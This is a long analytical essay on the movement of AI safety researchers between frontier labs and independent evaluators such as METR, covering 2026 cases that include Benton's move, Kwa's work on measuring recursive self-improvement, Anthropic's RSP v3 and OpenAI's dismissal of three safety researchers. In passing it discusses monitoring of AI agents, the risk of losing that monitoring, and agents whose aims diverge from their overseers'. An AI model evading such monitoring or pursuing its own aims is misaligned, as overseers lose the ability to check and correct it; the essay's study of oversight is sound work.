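Anthropic can also do harm by hiring from other labs. If Shlegeris is right that a concerned employee matters most at a reckless company, moving someone from a careless lab to a careful one may do more harm than hiring someone from a nonprofit. Leike led a team at OpenAI, which trained its later models without him. But he had resigned in frustration, and might have left even if Anthropic had not existed.

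The list has several weaknesses as evidence. Barnes wrote it from memory, and as a former OpenAI researcher she would more easily recall people from OpenAI than strangers from a university or a small nonprofit. At least three of the 21, Olah, Sam McCandlish and Jared Kaplan, helped found Anthropic, so it did not recruit them in the usual sense. She also put each person in only one group. Someone who trained at a nonprofit, spent three years at OpenAI and then joined Anthropic would count as coming from a lab, even if a donor had paid for the training.

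Barnes was looking for people with years of experience, so her list also leaves out beginners, who are most of the people donors pay to train. If Anthropic hired 50 people straight from training programmes, her list would not change, so the alumni records of programmes such as MATS are a better test of the subsidy complaint. Finally, Barnes gave no total for Anthropic's safety staff and no count of the researchers who stayed elsewhere, so readers can't work out what share of the field her 30 names represent.

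### Which people are scarce

Barnes counted technical researchers because most jobs at METR are technical, and she assumed these were the people METR might seem to be using up. She doesn't think they are vastly more important than others. Habryka thinks technical safety research is among the less valuable things for one more person to do. He thinks the field has more need of generalists, people who can start organisations and people who can explain the risks to politicians and the public.

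The commenter who had listed METR's staff agreed, and thought many of those staff had much more potential to do good than most of the researchers on Barnes's Anthropic list. The commenter had stopped seeing technical talent as vastly more important after MIRI gave up on solving the whole alignment problem and Christiano stopped working on alignment theory. If a full technical solution is out of reach, the field has a greater need for people who can persuade governments to slow AI development.

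This changes who is to blame for a shortage. If the field lacks technical researchers, Anthropic has taken the most. If it lacks organisers and communicators, nonprofits and funders compete for them too. One reply in the discussion noted that Coefficient Giving employs more such people than METR does. Habryka thought people had gone to METR and Apollo largely because of if-then commitments, at least at the time, and he considers that plan a waste. If he is right about the plan, independent organisations also drew people away from more useful work.

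Ryan Greenblatt, a technical researcher at Redwood, has tried to raise the status of AI policy work. In *Ryan Greenblatt's quick takes*, he lists advocacy groups where people could apply, including Encode AI and Americans for Responsible Innovation. He also thinks the field puts too little effort into bringing in new people. If it brought in more, each hire by a lab would matter less.

The argument about founders seems the strongest of these, because a founder creates jobs for other people. Barnes left OpenAI and built the group that became METR. If she had stayed, OpenAI would have kept one alignment researcher, but METR might not exist. However, nobody can identify in advance which lab employees would have founded something, and most people who leave a job don't start an organisation. None of the participants offered evidence that would settle which people are scarcest, such as how long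 different kinds of posts stay vacant.

### The claim that safety research inside labs does net harm

Some critics think that a safety researcher who joins a lab makes the world less safe, regardless of how the move affects other organisations. Remmelt Ellen gives four reasons in *Why I think it's net harmful to do technical safety research at AGI labs* (2024).

Ellen's first reason is that safety researchers can never catch up. They look for general methods of containing AI models while their colleagues make the models more complex and connect them to more of the outside world. The second is that safety work helps to build the product. Techniques for inspecting or aligning a model can make it easier to sell, and research on dangerous abilities can give colleagues ideas for new ones.

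Ellen also argues that competition changes what labs do and what they ask of their staff. DeepMind merged with another Google research group to do more commercial work, OpenAI took Microsoft as a partner, and Anthropic told investors that it would build a model ten times more capable. A researcher may therefore have to choose between unwelcome work and dismissal, and long hours among well-paid colleagues may impair their judgement. Ellen's only example of managers redirecting safety staff is a third-hand rumour about Google. The last reason is safety-washing, in which a visible safety team helps a lab recruit idealistic engineers, lobby politicians and reassure customers.

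Two of these reasons have little to do with who employs the researcher. If containing AI models is hopeless, the work is futile at Redwood too, and a lab can build products with techniques that a nonprofit publishes. The other two, pressure on employees and safety-washing, are specific to labs, so donors should give them more weight when judging a move into a lab.

One commenter replied that the lab will fill the post anyway, probably with someone less skilled and less concerned about safety. If a worried researcher declined the job, the safety-washing would continue almost as effectively, and the lab would lose someone who might have influenced colleagues' beliefs. The commenter would even encourage worried people to take jobs making models more capable, because managers can easily dismiss warnings from a safety team but may listen to an engineer. Still, the commenter thought funding for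 safety research outside the labs was probably better. The reply also weakens the case for joining a lab, since a researcher whom the lab can easily replace does little good there as well as little harm.

Ellen objected to treating the decision to work at a lab as a choice for one person at a time. If 80,000 Hours and similar organisations stopped recommending lab jobs and explained why, a whole community might withdraw its support, and Ellen would accept less talented people filling the posts. Another reader asked whether 80,000 Hours' recommendations lend the labs credibility. A lab would find it harder to replace the approval of most people who study AI risk than to replace one researcher. But Ellen gave no evidence that so many people would act together, and a partial boycott might mainly remove the most scrupulous staff.

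Ellen complained that the 80,000 Hours job board listed lab jobs such as product engineer and IT support, and that many people would apply without reading its warnings. 80,000 Hours removed one of the listings but disagreed with Ellen, saying that lab jobs, even some outside safety, could be the best step for some of its readers. It later advised against most lab jobs outside safety, security and governance, which is closer to Ellen's position.

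Defenders of lab work also said that employees could warn the public if a lab became reckless, and that current models were not yet dangerous enough to require whistleblowing. Ellen disagreed. She knew of no safety researcher who had blown the whistle on their lab, and thought that waiting for clear danger would leave no margin for error. A few months later, Leike publicly criticised OpenAI for putting "shiny products" ahead of safety, but he did so as he was leaving the company.

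## The case for leaving labs to work in independent organisations

Leike criticised OpenAI when he left for another lab. In September 2026, Joe Benton and Josh Engels criticised the industry as they left it, having moved from Anthropic and Google DeepMind to METR. People who favour moves out of the labs worry that labs employ too much of the field's talent. They also argue that many safety researchers could now do the most good by helping outsiders find out what is happening inside the labs.

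Benton made the fullest case in his essay of 11 September. He had meant to write about his decision later, but that week another Anthropic researcher, Jacob Coxon, resigned and warned publicly that AI could kill everyone, so Benton decided to say more right away.

### Benton's argument

Benton begins with frontier labs' race towards recursive self-improvement. He thinks that within a couple of years there may be AI agents smarter than any living person, with aims that differ from their overseers'. Progress could then go from fast to uncontrollable. He thinks humanity may not survive this, and that making it safe would take far more preparation.

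In his view, competition makes every frontier lab spend too little on safety, because the consequences of falling behind are too severe. Anthropic had not had an incident as severe as the attack on Hugging Face, but he thinks that was partly luck. Many safety researchers he knows want to do the right thing but see no good option, because less conscientious people will take over if they stop, and they may take part in enormous harm if they continue.

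If competition is the cause, one lab can't solve the problem by behaving well. Benton therefore looks to restraint across all labs, and thinks that even holding AI progress at today's pace could be a win. He is optimistic that people can build the technical tools for this. But companies that agreed to slow down together could face antitrust liability, so they would need legal cover. Political will is also missing, and he doubts it will appear while nobody outside the companies can see what they are doing and a lab could lose control of its systems without the public ever knowing.

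So he went to METR to help show that independent checks are possible. He also wants the public to demand more from the companies, including disclosure of how fast their models are improving, stricter reporting of accidents and near-misses, and safety frameworks that meet a minimum standard. He wants outsiders to verify that the companies follow those frameworks.

Benton's account of competition and Nanda's experience at DeepMind could both be right, though they seem to conflict. Nanda says a motivated employee there can find plenty of useful safety work that nobody opposes, but is mostly talking about measures that cost the company little, such as a cheap monitor. Benton is worried about measures that would slow the company down, and an insider who is good at getting monitors adopted may be no better than anyone else at winning support for those.

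Benton's claim that visibility leads to political will is less secure. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), Coxon's resignation post had more than 115 million views within about a day. *Anthropic Researcher's Resignation Propels AI Risk into the Public Eye* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) describes a surge of public attention over the following days, which the heads of frontier labs increased by calling for a slowdown themselves. Coxon had mainly given his view of the danger and described his colleagues' private fears, which he could do without an audit. If a warning can move the public this much, political will may depend less on outside evaluators than Benton thinks. But attention fades, and any agreement to limit the pace of AI would need someone to check that the companies were keeping it. Benton's case for visibility may be stronger as an argument about enforcing restraint than about winning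 support for it.

Benton explains his own choice and doesn't say every safety researcher should leave. Barnes counts 30 experienced technical safety researchers at Anthropic and four to six at METR, which gives some support to a more general claim. If one of them moved from Anthropic to METR, Anthropic's group would shrink by about 3% and METR's would grow by roughly a fifth. If each extra researcher matters less as a team grows, moves in this direction should do good on balance. However, the researcher may give up a chance to change how Anthropic trains a model, since someone at METR can only report on it.

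### The moves of August and September 2026

Benton had led a safety research team at Anthropic, and Engels had worked on safety at Google DeepMind. International Business Times reported that both called for more openness about incidents involving advanced AI in interviews with NBC News. They said that at METR they would investigate cases in which AI systems stray from people's instructions or intentions.

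Rif A. Saurous, who had been at Google for 19 years, also joined METR, as did Redwood's chief scientist, Ryan Greenblatt. In late November, METR listed Engels, Saurous and Greenblatt among its technical staff, along with Tom Cunningham, who had joined earlier from OpenAI. The list doesn't give previous employers or starting dates, so it doesn't show whether other lab staff had followed by December. Three people from two labs are too few to establish a trend, and METR lost Thomas Kwa to OpenAI in the same half-year.

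Greenblatt's move is different because he went from one nonprofit to another. The number of people working outside the labs stayed the same, and Redwood lost one of its most senior researchers. He had already helped METR with the Hugging Face investigation. A donor who supports both organisations should count his move as a gain only if he can do something at METR that he couldn't do at Redwood. METR's access to labs might be a reason to think he can.

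### METR's money

METR announced its $71 million in commitments on 14 August, about two weeks before Benton left Anthropic. METR's *Updates* lists uses for the money, including tracking recursive self-improvement, evaluating the systems labs use to monitor their AI agents, and investigating incidents. Benton and Engels said they were going to METR to investigate incidents. METR didn't say it had set money aside for hiring lab staff, so the timing doesn't prove that the new funding paid for either hire.

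Money on this scale makes such hires possible. If a senior researcher costs METR $500,000 a year in salary and overheads, three would cost $1.5 million a year, about 2% of the commitments. METR could afford many more, so the number of outward moves probably depends more on how many lab researchers are willing to give up their shares. Coxon left two months before any of his shares would have vested (become his to keep). Someone whose shares have already vested gives up less by leaving, so METR may find it easier to recruit people who have been at a lab for some time.

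METR can't accept donations that employees of frontier labs make or direct. A lab researcher who wants to support METR therefore can't keep a well-paid lab job and donate part of the salary, but can go and work there.

### What former lab staff bring

Outside evaluators need to know what to ask for. Suppose an evaluator asks whether a lab monitors its AI agents, and the lab truthfully answers that it does. A former employee might know to ask which agents the monitor leaves out, who reads its alerts, and what happened after the last one. The lab's staff might answer these questions honestly if asked but never volunteer the information.

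This kind of knowledge became more useful in October 2026. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that the company had begun giving a METR team much the same access as employees, so that evaluators would understand its systems nearly as well as it does. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reported that the team had six people, who worked in Anthropic's offices on the company's equipment. Six people can't read everything in a large company, and a colleague who knows where to look could save them weeks. The evidence can also be hard to interpret. After its first assessment under this arrangement, METR reported that much of what it saw had several plausible interpretations, and that Anthropic's own researchers were unsure about it too.

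But evaluators can ask good questions about a lab without having worked there. A METR employee found several new weaknesses in Anthropic's monitoring in March, months before Benton left the company. Former lab staff also don't always study their old lab. Saurous contributed to *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026), a METR study of how well publicly available models can do AI research. The study needed no confidential information from Google, and because it has eleven contributors, nobody outside METR can tell what he added.

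Former employees also have credibility with the press. Journalists covered Benton and Engels changing jobs as national news. They would hardly have done so for two evaluators moving between nonprofits. People also listen more to a warning when the speaker has given something up to make it. Coxon told Axios that he would "no longer have anything to gain" from a higher valuation of Anthropic. Benton could vouch for the sincerity of Evan Hubinger, his manager at Anthropic, who puts the chance that AI kills everyone above 10%. A reader who suspects that lab employees exaggerate the danger to advertise their products has less reason to suspect someone who has left.

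There is less evidence that former lab staff have special credibility with lawmakers. Painter's Senate testimony was about the Hugging Face incident, and senators seem to have wanted to hear from METR because it had investigated the attack. If former lab staff improve METR's reports, they may influence lawmakers without meeting them.

The last advantage is contacts. A former employee knows whom to call, and people inside the lab may speak more freely to somebody they trust. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works in Constellation, a shared research centre that also hosts some lab staff. Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that these ties are grounds for disqualification. An accountant who had lived with or dated the people they were auditing would generally have to withdraw, and Gyges thinks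 METR would struggle to meet that standard.

Former lab staff make this problem harder to avoid, because the person who knows most about a lab's systems may have spent years working with the people who built them. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, criticises the independence checklist of the AI Evaluator Forum, an association of evaluation organisations. The checklist covers whether evaluators work for the company at the time of the evaluation, but not whether they recently left. The scientific journal *PNAS*, by comparison, treats competing interests from the previous 48 months as relevant. Cunningham, who had recently worked at OpenAI, helped with a May 2026 METR report that covered the company, and the report's checklist did not mention his former job. METR says it discloses any conflicts it can't remove. Reporting past employers would be an easy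 way to do so, and it would let readers judge former employees' work without depriving METR of their knowledge.

### What they can't say, and how soon it goes out of date

People who leave a lab generally still have a duty to keep its secrets, which limits what they can tell the public. Benton left Anthropic because outsiders couldn't see what the company was doing. His essay usefully describes the fears of some of his former colleagues, but the incidents he mentions were already public, and he reveals nothing about Anthropic's unreleased models or how well its safeguards work.

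At METR he can only partly get around this. Evaluators with permission to look inside a lab can ask to see documents they first saw as employees, then try to negotiate what they may publish. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the evaluators were free to state their main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence they had found most informative, saying it could help other AI developers. METR could disclose the removal and say whether its findings depended on the missing material. Readers still had to decide how far to trust METR's conclusions without seeing most of that evidence.

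METR also has its own confidentiality rules, with six levels ranging from public information to information that it keeps within a small internal group (METR, 2026). These rules protect labs against leaks and give them a reason to share more. But they may also prevent a recruit from a lab from seeing some of what METR's embedded evaluators have learned, even when that recruit would understand it best.

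Knowledge of a lab's systems also goes out of date quickly. METR published its evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in late June 2026. By mid-September OpenAI had released GPT-6 Astra, and Hiscott and Hendrycks were reporting concerns that the new model was harder to monitor for misaligned behaviour. Someone who had left OpenAI in June would already have been one model behind on monitoring, which matters a great deal to an evaluator. Names of internal tools and details of training will date fastest. Knowing how a lab makes decisions, and what excuses people give when a test produces an awkward result, should stay useful for longer.

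METR's six embedded evaluators can see Anthropic's current systems, while Benton's knowledge of them ends in August, which weakens the case for hiring a former employee mainly for inside information. Evaluators who return regularly can keep their knowledge up to date without ever having worked for the company. But their access depends on the company. Gyges points out that Anthropic can withdraw any authority METR has over it, and also considers METR too small for the job. Hiring more people from labs would help with METR's size but wouldn't give it any legal powers. Benton's demands on the companies would probably need legislation to be binding, and he says himself that no organisation can do this alone.

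### What the lab loses

When Benton left, Anthropic lost a safety team leader who thought the whole industry was going too fast. Google DeepMind lost someone who had helped set its research direction. In December 2025, Engels, Nanda and six colleagues had published *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, which explained why their team had stopped trying to reverse-engineer AI models completely and was working on more immediate safety problems.

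How much a lab loses when a worried researcher leaves depends on who remains. By Shlegeris's reasoning, Anthropic can spare one more easily than a careless company could. A company with only ten people like Benton would lose a tenth of them when one resigned. The strongest candidates for moving to independent organisations are therefore people at labs with large safety teams.

A series of departures over the risks of AI could also leave a lab with a less worried staff, even if the lab filled every post with someone equally skilled. Anyone who gives up valuable shares over those risks probably cares about them more than the average colleague does.

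Researchers can also speak out without leaving. Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied to Coxon's post with "Jacob is correct here", according to Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026). He kept his job and whatever influence goes with it. However, an employee who speaks out still depends on the employer's tolerance and can't publish an independent assessment of the company. Hubinger could tell the public that people inside are frightened without resigning, but Benton also wants outsiders to be able to check what the companies say about their own safety, and he had to leave for that.

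### Whose influence an outward move represents

People who leave labs for nonprofits bring the labs' training with them, just as Hanna Reyes, the invented evaluator, took a nonprofit's test into a lab. Anthropic paid for the experience that makes Benton useful to METR, and Google paid Saurous for 19 years. Donors who complain that labs hire people trained with charitable money should also count these cases, where a lab paid and a nonprofit benefited. Benton's earlier job at Redwood may also have contributed to his work at METR.

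Former lab staff may bring a lab's assumptions with them to an evaluator, such as the optimism about alignment that one of 80,000 Hours' experts noticed at labs. Benton plainly hasn't absorbed that optimism, but a quieter recruit might have without anyone noticing, and might accept a safeguard as adequate because it was normal at their last job.

METR has not yet influenced a lab just by hiring Benton. Suppose he discovers a gap in Anthropic's monitoring, METR reports it and Anthropic closes it. METR could claim credit if the person it would otherwise have hired would have missed the gap. But if Benton had stayed at Anthropic, he might have found the same gap and had it closed without telling anyone outside. METR's only contribution would then be the public report, which could prompt other labs to check their own systems unless Anthropic had redacted the relevant paragraph.

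## Can a safety researcher inside a lab change what it does? Three cases from 2026

If safety researchers influence the labs they join, some of them should have changed something that outsiders can see. Three cases from 2026 offer better evidence of whether they do than Carlsmith's essay, which describes his hopes before he started at Anthropic, or Shlegeris's, whose ten worried employees are hypothetical. Holden Karnofsky led the rewriting of Anthropic's main safety policy, Thomas Kwa left METR for OpenAI to measure recursive self-improvement, and OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, one of whom had been METR's technical contact at the company. Most people who move are less well known than these five and have less say in what a lab does, so the cases probably overstate what a typical recruit can achieve.

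### Karnofsky and the scaling policy

Karnofsky co-founded Open Philanthropy and helped run it until July 2023. In 2024 he left for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a foreign policy think tank. Open Philanthropy credited him with many of the ideas behind its grants and with recruiting and training a generation of its leaders. He said he no longer did much grantmaking and that his marriage to Anthropic's president was another reason to avoid confusion about his role in funding decisions. About a year after Anthropic adopted its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, he began spending much of his time advising the company on it. He joined Anthropic's staff in January 2025 to work mainly on the policy.

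Karnofsky knew the policy well because he had helped to invent it. In 2023 he and METR developed and pitched the idea that a company should say in advance which safeguards it needs before its models reach a given level of ability. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* he recalls hoping that companies would hurry to prepare safeguards to avoid falling short in public, and that regulators could later require whatever had worked. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Williams and Freund of GovAI, an AI policy institute, count 11 other companies that have adopted similar frameworks, and say that these became a foundation for laws in California, New York and the European Union. This is probably the largest change in labs' behaviour that Karnofsky has helped to bring about, and he did his part from outside, more than a year before he took a job at a lab.

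He says he spent about a year pushing for the change made in version 3 and led the development of the new policy. Williams and Freund also say he led the work.

Version 3 drops the old promise to pause when safeguards weren't ready. It also separates what Anthropic will do whatever its competitors do from what it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic's own commitments are mostly to keep the protections it already has. The industry recommendations include security strong enough to stop a hostile state from stealing a model.

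Version 3 also introduced two kinds of public document. The Frontier Safety Roadmap lists non-binding goals that Anthropic considers ambitious but achievable. In Risk Reports, due every three to six months, Anthropic assesses the dangers of its models, including some that only its staff use, and explains why it is going ahead with them.

Karnofsky bases much of his argument for these changes on what he saw inside the company. He believes the old policy made it much harder to trick Anthropic's models into helping someone build a chemical or biological weapon. This took work from many teams with other priorities. Some had to build filters into the products, and others had to deal with customers whose harmless requests the filters blocked. He thinks they cooperated because everyone knew the company had publicly set itself this goal. He is less sure that the goal deserved so much effort.

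The next set of safeguards was far more demanding. Anthropic's leaders saw a reasonable chance that its models would cross the relevant thresholds within two years. Karnofsky saw no plausible way to protect the models against state-backed attackers by then without drastically slowing development, perhaps for years. Declaring that a model had crossed a threshold would therefore have triggered a pause that he thought would badly damage the company and do the public little good. He felt enormous pressure to find that the models lacked the dangerous abilities, although he doesn't think the company made unreasonable judgements. An outside adviser might never have learned of this pressure. Karnofsky's experience gives some support to Nanda's claim that people inside a lab know better which safety measures will work there.

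But a job at a lab can also change the person who takes it. When Karnofsky left for Carnegie, he described his project as a framework in which companies promise to have protections ready in time or pause until they do. By 2026 he thought binding commitments were harder to get right than he had realised. Commenters on *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* disagreed about how far he had shifted. Habryka complained that many Anthropic employees had described the policy to him as a firm commitment, but he exempted Karnofsky, who he thought had been clear and consistent. Another commenter replied that Karnofsky had written the report *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction*.

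Both views have some merit. METR's original 2023 description of such policies already allowed a careful company to continue if others rushed ahead, as long as it admitted that continuing was no longer safe. However, Karnofsky also says he would have pushed for a much less ambitious first version if he had known how hard it would be to revise. He attributes his change of mind to experience, but a sceptic could attribute it to his position at the company, and outsiders cannot separate the two influences.

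### A gain or a retreat

People outside Anthropic who share its worries about AI disagreed on whether version 3 was an improvement. Williams and Freund disliked it at first, mainly because it dropped the promise to pause, but later saw it more positively. They had always doubted that Anthropic would pause, and they thought it more honest to drop the promise than to keep one it wouldn't honour. They also valued the Roadmap and the Risk Reports. They remained worried that other companies would use the change as an excuse to weaken their own policies, and that Anthropic still sets its own goals and judges its own progress.

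Zvi Mowshowitz was harsher. He thought Anthropic had broken its promises, and that what remained was "no commitments, only statements of intent". He still preferred an open announcement to a promise that the company would quietly break later.

He also collected other reactions. Habryka thought the old policy was unworkable and Anthropic was right to abandon it, but that people should hold the company accountable for having made the promise. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded MIRI, wrote that he would feel betrayed if he had ever believed in the policy. Ruben Bloom recalled that Anthropic employees first reassured him that the company would not push forward the frontier of AI capabilities and, after it did, pointed to the scaling policy instead. The researcher known as davidad defended Anthropic, arguing that voluntary slowdowns were no longer realistic and that the company was doing good.

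Most of these critics saw a retreat from a promise, though several thought Anthropic should never have made it. Whether Karnofsky caused the retreat is less certain. He doesn't believe such a policy would make any frontier lab slow down much on its own. If he is right, somebody else in his job would probably have dropped the promise too, or Anthropic would have found a way around it. Karnofsky seems to have had more effect on when the promise was dropped and what replaced it. Williams and Freund say no other frontier company explains its decisions to go ahead in such a structured way, so the Risk Reports are the best candidate for something Anthropic wouldn't have produced without him. But he worked with colleagues whose contributions aren't public, and one of them might have proposed the same thing.

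It is also hard to say which organisations should share the credit. Open Philanthropy employed him when he first worked on scaling policies, METR developed them with him, and Carnegie gave him time to continue. He also had a close family tie to Anthropic, so he might have advised the company wherever he worked. A donor who hoped he would influence Anthropic would still have to decide whether the result was good. He changed the policy, but some people who share his fears about AI think he weakened it.

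### Kwa and the measurement of recursive self-improvement

Kwa lists MIRI and METR as earlier employers on his LessWrong profile. He spent about 20 months at METR, where his work included the time horizon, which measures the length of tasks an AI model can complete by how long they would take a skilled person. In July 2026 METR published his estimate of how much AI was helping researchers at Anthropic. The company had reported that its contributors were merging eight times as much code per day as before AI. Kwa argued that, under standard economic assumptions, this plausibly meant AI had more than doubled what a researcher could do. He was relying on a figure Anthropic had chosen to release and had no way to look for a better one.

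This shortage of data was one of his reasons for leaving. He wants to tell the world whether recursive self-improvement is imminent. That requires a model of how it would unfold, and he thought he could build a better one at OpenAI. He also said that he had been unproductive at METR for reasons specific to him, and that he would learn something from working in industry. He said money was not the largest factor.

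Around the end of August, the day before he started at OpenAI, Kwa published a list of his opinions in case they became harder to express or he changed his mind. He thought that OpenAI lacked the thoughtfulness needed to build superhuman AI responsibly, and that the world would be better off if it stopped training new models. He also thought it had probably underrated GPT-5.6's ability to speed up AI research. Under OpenAI's safety policy, a model should be rated "High" if it helps as much as giving every researcher a very capable mid-career engineer as an assistant. Kwa believed GPT-5.6 very likely helped more than that, though he acknowledged that OpenAI might have data showing otherwise.

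He thinks the average research engineer who wants to do as much good as possible should work at METR rather than OpenAI or Anthropic, because someone without a specific reason to be at a lab can direct far more resources while working at METR. He thought he had such a reason, and he set a deadline for proving it. If his team can't publish something meaningful within four to six months, he thinks his work could easily do more harm than good, and he will probably quit or move to another post inside the company. Counting from his first day, the deadline falls between the end of December 2026 and the end of February 2027.

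Kwa had also drafted a list of other conditions under which he should quit. He was open in principle to letting a committee of friends judge his work and press him to leave, but expected this to be difficult. The deadline leaves him a lot of discretion, because he will have to decide what counts as meaningful. He had some sign that OpenAI's leaders wanted the team to publish something, but didn't know whether it would be important.

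### Would measuring progress speed it up?

Many who replied to Kwa thought he was making a serious mistake. With a detailed model of recursive self-improvement, OpenAI would know what was holding its research back and how to divide its computing power between training AI models and running them. Staff could also treat the measured rate of progress as a score to raise. One critic thought building such a model was arguably worse than working on self-improvement directly, because a good one could make everyone else working on self-improvement more effective.

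A former OpenAI employee was more worried that Kwa would persuade the company's researchers that recursive self-improvement was real, and so make them race harder. In this critic's experience, many of them don't take it very seriously. A senior Anthropic employee had told the critic that Anthropic would move about twice as fast if all its staff fully felt that such powerful AI was coming. The critic's own "wild" guess for OpenAI was four times as fast. The critic advised Kwa to spend a few weeks learning the company's culture and then quit.

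Others doubted the benefits. Several critics thought a ban on recursive self-improvement could pass without a better model of it, because legislators don't read fine technical detail. One expected OpenAI to tell Kwa about the good effects of his work, such as more spending on safeguards, and play down the effects he wouldn't like. His friends outside would then judge from the same one-sided evidence, so even a committee of them might not notice that he should leave. Another critic thought the move would hurt METR, whose skill at measuring AI progress had given labs a reason to cooperate with it. OpenAI was now hiring some of that skill.

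Kwa conceded that he couldn't rule out the guess of a fourfold speed-up, which alarmed him, and agreed that tests designed to measure self-improvement were, on average, a bad idea. He preferred evidence such as staff surveys, records of what AI agents had done and the quality-adjusted amount of code written, because he thought it would speed the company up less for the same gain in understanding. During his first weeks he planned to watch whether the researchers he interviewed became more eager to pursue self-improvement. He could quit early if OpenAI's data seemed unlikely to teach him much.

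He continued to defend the need for measurement. He argued that nobody could enforce a ban on something nobody understands, and that even a simple rule, such as forbidding companies to use AI less than nine months old for AI research, would need a justification before it could pass. He also denied that OpenAI had hired him to produce a headline chart, saying that no one had asked for one in seven interviews.

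Kwa gave his weakest answer when a commenter asked whether OpenAI, which is openly trying to achieve recursive self-improvement, had agreed that he could avoid work likely to hasten it. He had talked to some people there but did not consider the matter settled. His plan depends on that agreement, because without it he could avoid such work only by quitting.

Kwa also had supporters. A new colleague at OpenAI expected researchers to slow down if they saw evidence that AI capabilities were rising unpredictably fast. Another commenter thought Kwa would do more to make society take the danger seriously than to bring it closer. The two sides disagreed mainly about how people at OpenAI would react on learning that self-improvement was close. Some would presumably slow down and others would work harder, but people in the discussion had only impressions of which group was larger.

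### What Kwa's team published

OpenAI soon released data on how much its models were speeding up its own research. The figures in the announcement, *Research acceleration*, came partly from a random 2% of conversations between January and July 2026. Kwa commented on 6 September that he had joined only the week before and had contributed little to the announcement, because his colleagues had already written most of it and he was being cautious about acceleration. He was happy that OpenAI was so open and hoped other companies would do the same.

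The timing makes Kwa's influence harder to demonstrate. On 8 September, Fortune (2026) reported on a post in which OpenAI admitted it had not yet found a safe way to reach full recursive self-improvement with its models still aligned. So OpenAI was already publishing data and uncomfortable admissions before he could have had much effect. If his team publishes more in early 2027, he will have passed his own test, but the next-best hire might have passed it too. To show influence, he would need to point to something published that his colleagues or managers would otherwise have left out.

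Soon after joining OpenAI, Kwa also postponed the work he had come to do. The company had so many urgent problems that he expected to spend most of the next few weeks on other tasks, which he thought were more reliably good. He planned to return to the measurements after consulting well-informed people inside and outside the company. This was prudent and lowered the risk his critics feared. But in those weeks OpenAI mainly gained a capable researcher whom METR had employed for 20 months. For that period, at least, the move fits the talent-pipeline reading better than the influence reading.

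### The dismissals at OpenAI

In the third case, the *Wall Street Journal* reported on 1 October that OpenAI had dismissed three researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Korbak had previously worked at the UK AI Security Institute and Balesni at Apollo Research. In 2025 Korbak and Balesni were lead authors on a paper, written with researchers from several labs and nonprofits, that urged developers to preserve their ability to monitor a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it answers.

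At OpenAI they worked on the same concern. Balesni's job involved the company's commitments to keep its models open to monitoring, according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). He and Korbak also worked on OpenAI's investigation of the Hugging Face incident, and Korbak was METR's technical contact for it. Forlini reported in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (2026) that Wang was a programme manager on the safety team.

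The three published a four-page letter on 8 October. They denied leaking to *The Information*, a news site, concerns about OpenAI's ability to monitor its Astra model, and denied any wrongdoing in their dealings with METR. They feared that OpenAI would use their dismissal to justify ending its work with METR or giving outside evaluators much less access. They also said such abrupt dismissals were making former colleagues afraid to speak. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Fired Safety Researchers Deny Misconduct* (2026) lists the letter's addressees, who included OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee. Paul Christiano, whom the OpenAI Foundation had named to its safety and security committee a month earlier, may therefore have received the letter.

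Each of the three gave a different account of what OpenAI had told them. Korbak said the head of safety told him, in person and not in writing, that the problem was the way he communicated with METR. A security guard then took his badge and walked him out. Korbak replied that talking to METR was his job. He believes the real reason was that he had been warning for months that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor its agents' reasoning.

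Balesni said OpenAI told him he was "speaking too much to third party safety organizations", according to Egypt Independent's *Fired OpenAI safety researchers say they were pushed out over ‘suspicious’ circumstances* (2026), a reprint of a CNN report. He took this as an accusation of leaking the company's intellectual property, which he denies doing. The letter says he took care to remove sensitive details from material before sharing it.

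Wang said OpenAI told her that she had accessed an executive's email. By her account, the company had given her that access for recruiting, and she had repeatedly asked the company to withdraw it when she no longer needed it. She said that after opening a sensitive message by accident, she told the executive within minutes.

OpenAI says that it would not dismiss anyone for raising concerns, and that an investigation found all three had broken clear rules on handling sensitive information. It told CNN that there were several violations and that none of the conduct behind the dismissals was a legally protected disclosure, but it did not publish details of them. In a memo to staff, a research leader wrote that they "strongly agree" with the three about the importance of working with outside safety groups.

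OpenAI's statements give Korbak's account some support. The company didn't link the dismissals to METR when it spoke to Forlini, but it told CNN that the violations went beyond mishandling information with an outside evaluation group, which implies that such mishandling was one of the complaints. The statements don't settle who was in the right. A lab can reasonably limit what its staff give to evaluators, and someone whose job is to talk to an evaluator could break those limits, or could stay within them and still annoy his managers. Wang's case may have had little to do with outside evaluators, so there may be no single explanation for the three dismissals.

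It is hard to tell how much the three researchers changed at OpenAI before they left. The company itself brought in METR to investigate the Hugging Face incident, and another engineer could have served as the contact, though perhaps less helpfully. Korbak, one of the field's leading experts on monitoring AI agents, gave months of warnings. If he is right that OpenAI was losing its ability to monitor its agents, his warnings were not enough to stop it, and if he is wrong, they are not evidence of influence either. Shlegeris had imagined a careless company that would keep worried employees only while keeping them was less trouble than firing them, and by the researchers' account, something similar happened to them.

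After the dismissals, Balesni said that former colleagues were afraid to speak and feared the company would search their personal phones for messages to outsiders. He worried that this would lead OpenAI to cut corners on safety in private. His account is second-hand and he has a grievance, but outsiders would struggle to verify it even if it were accurate, because frightened employees tend not to give interviews. On 23 October, EconoTimes' *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Amid Dispute Over Outside Audits* (2026) still reported two conflicting accounts.

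### Personal and institutional channels

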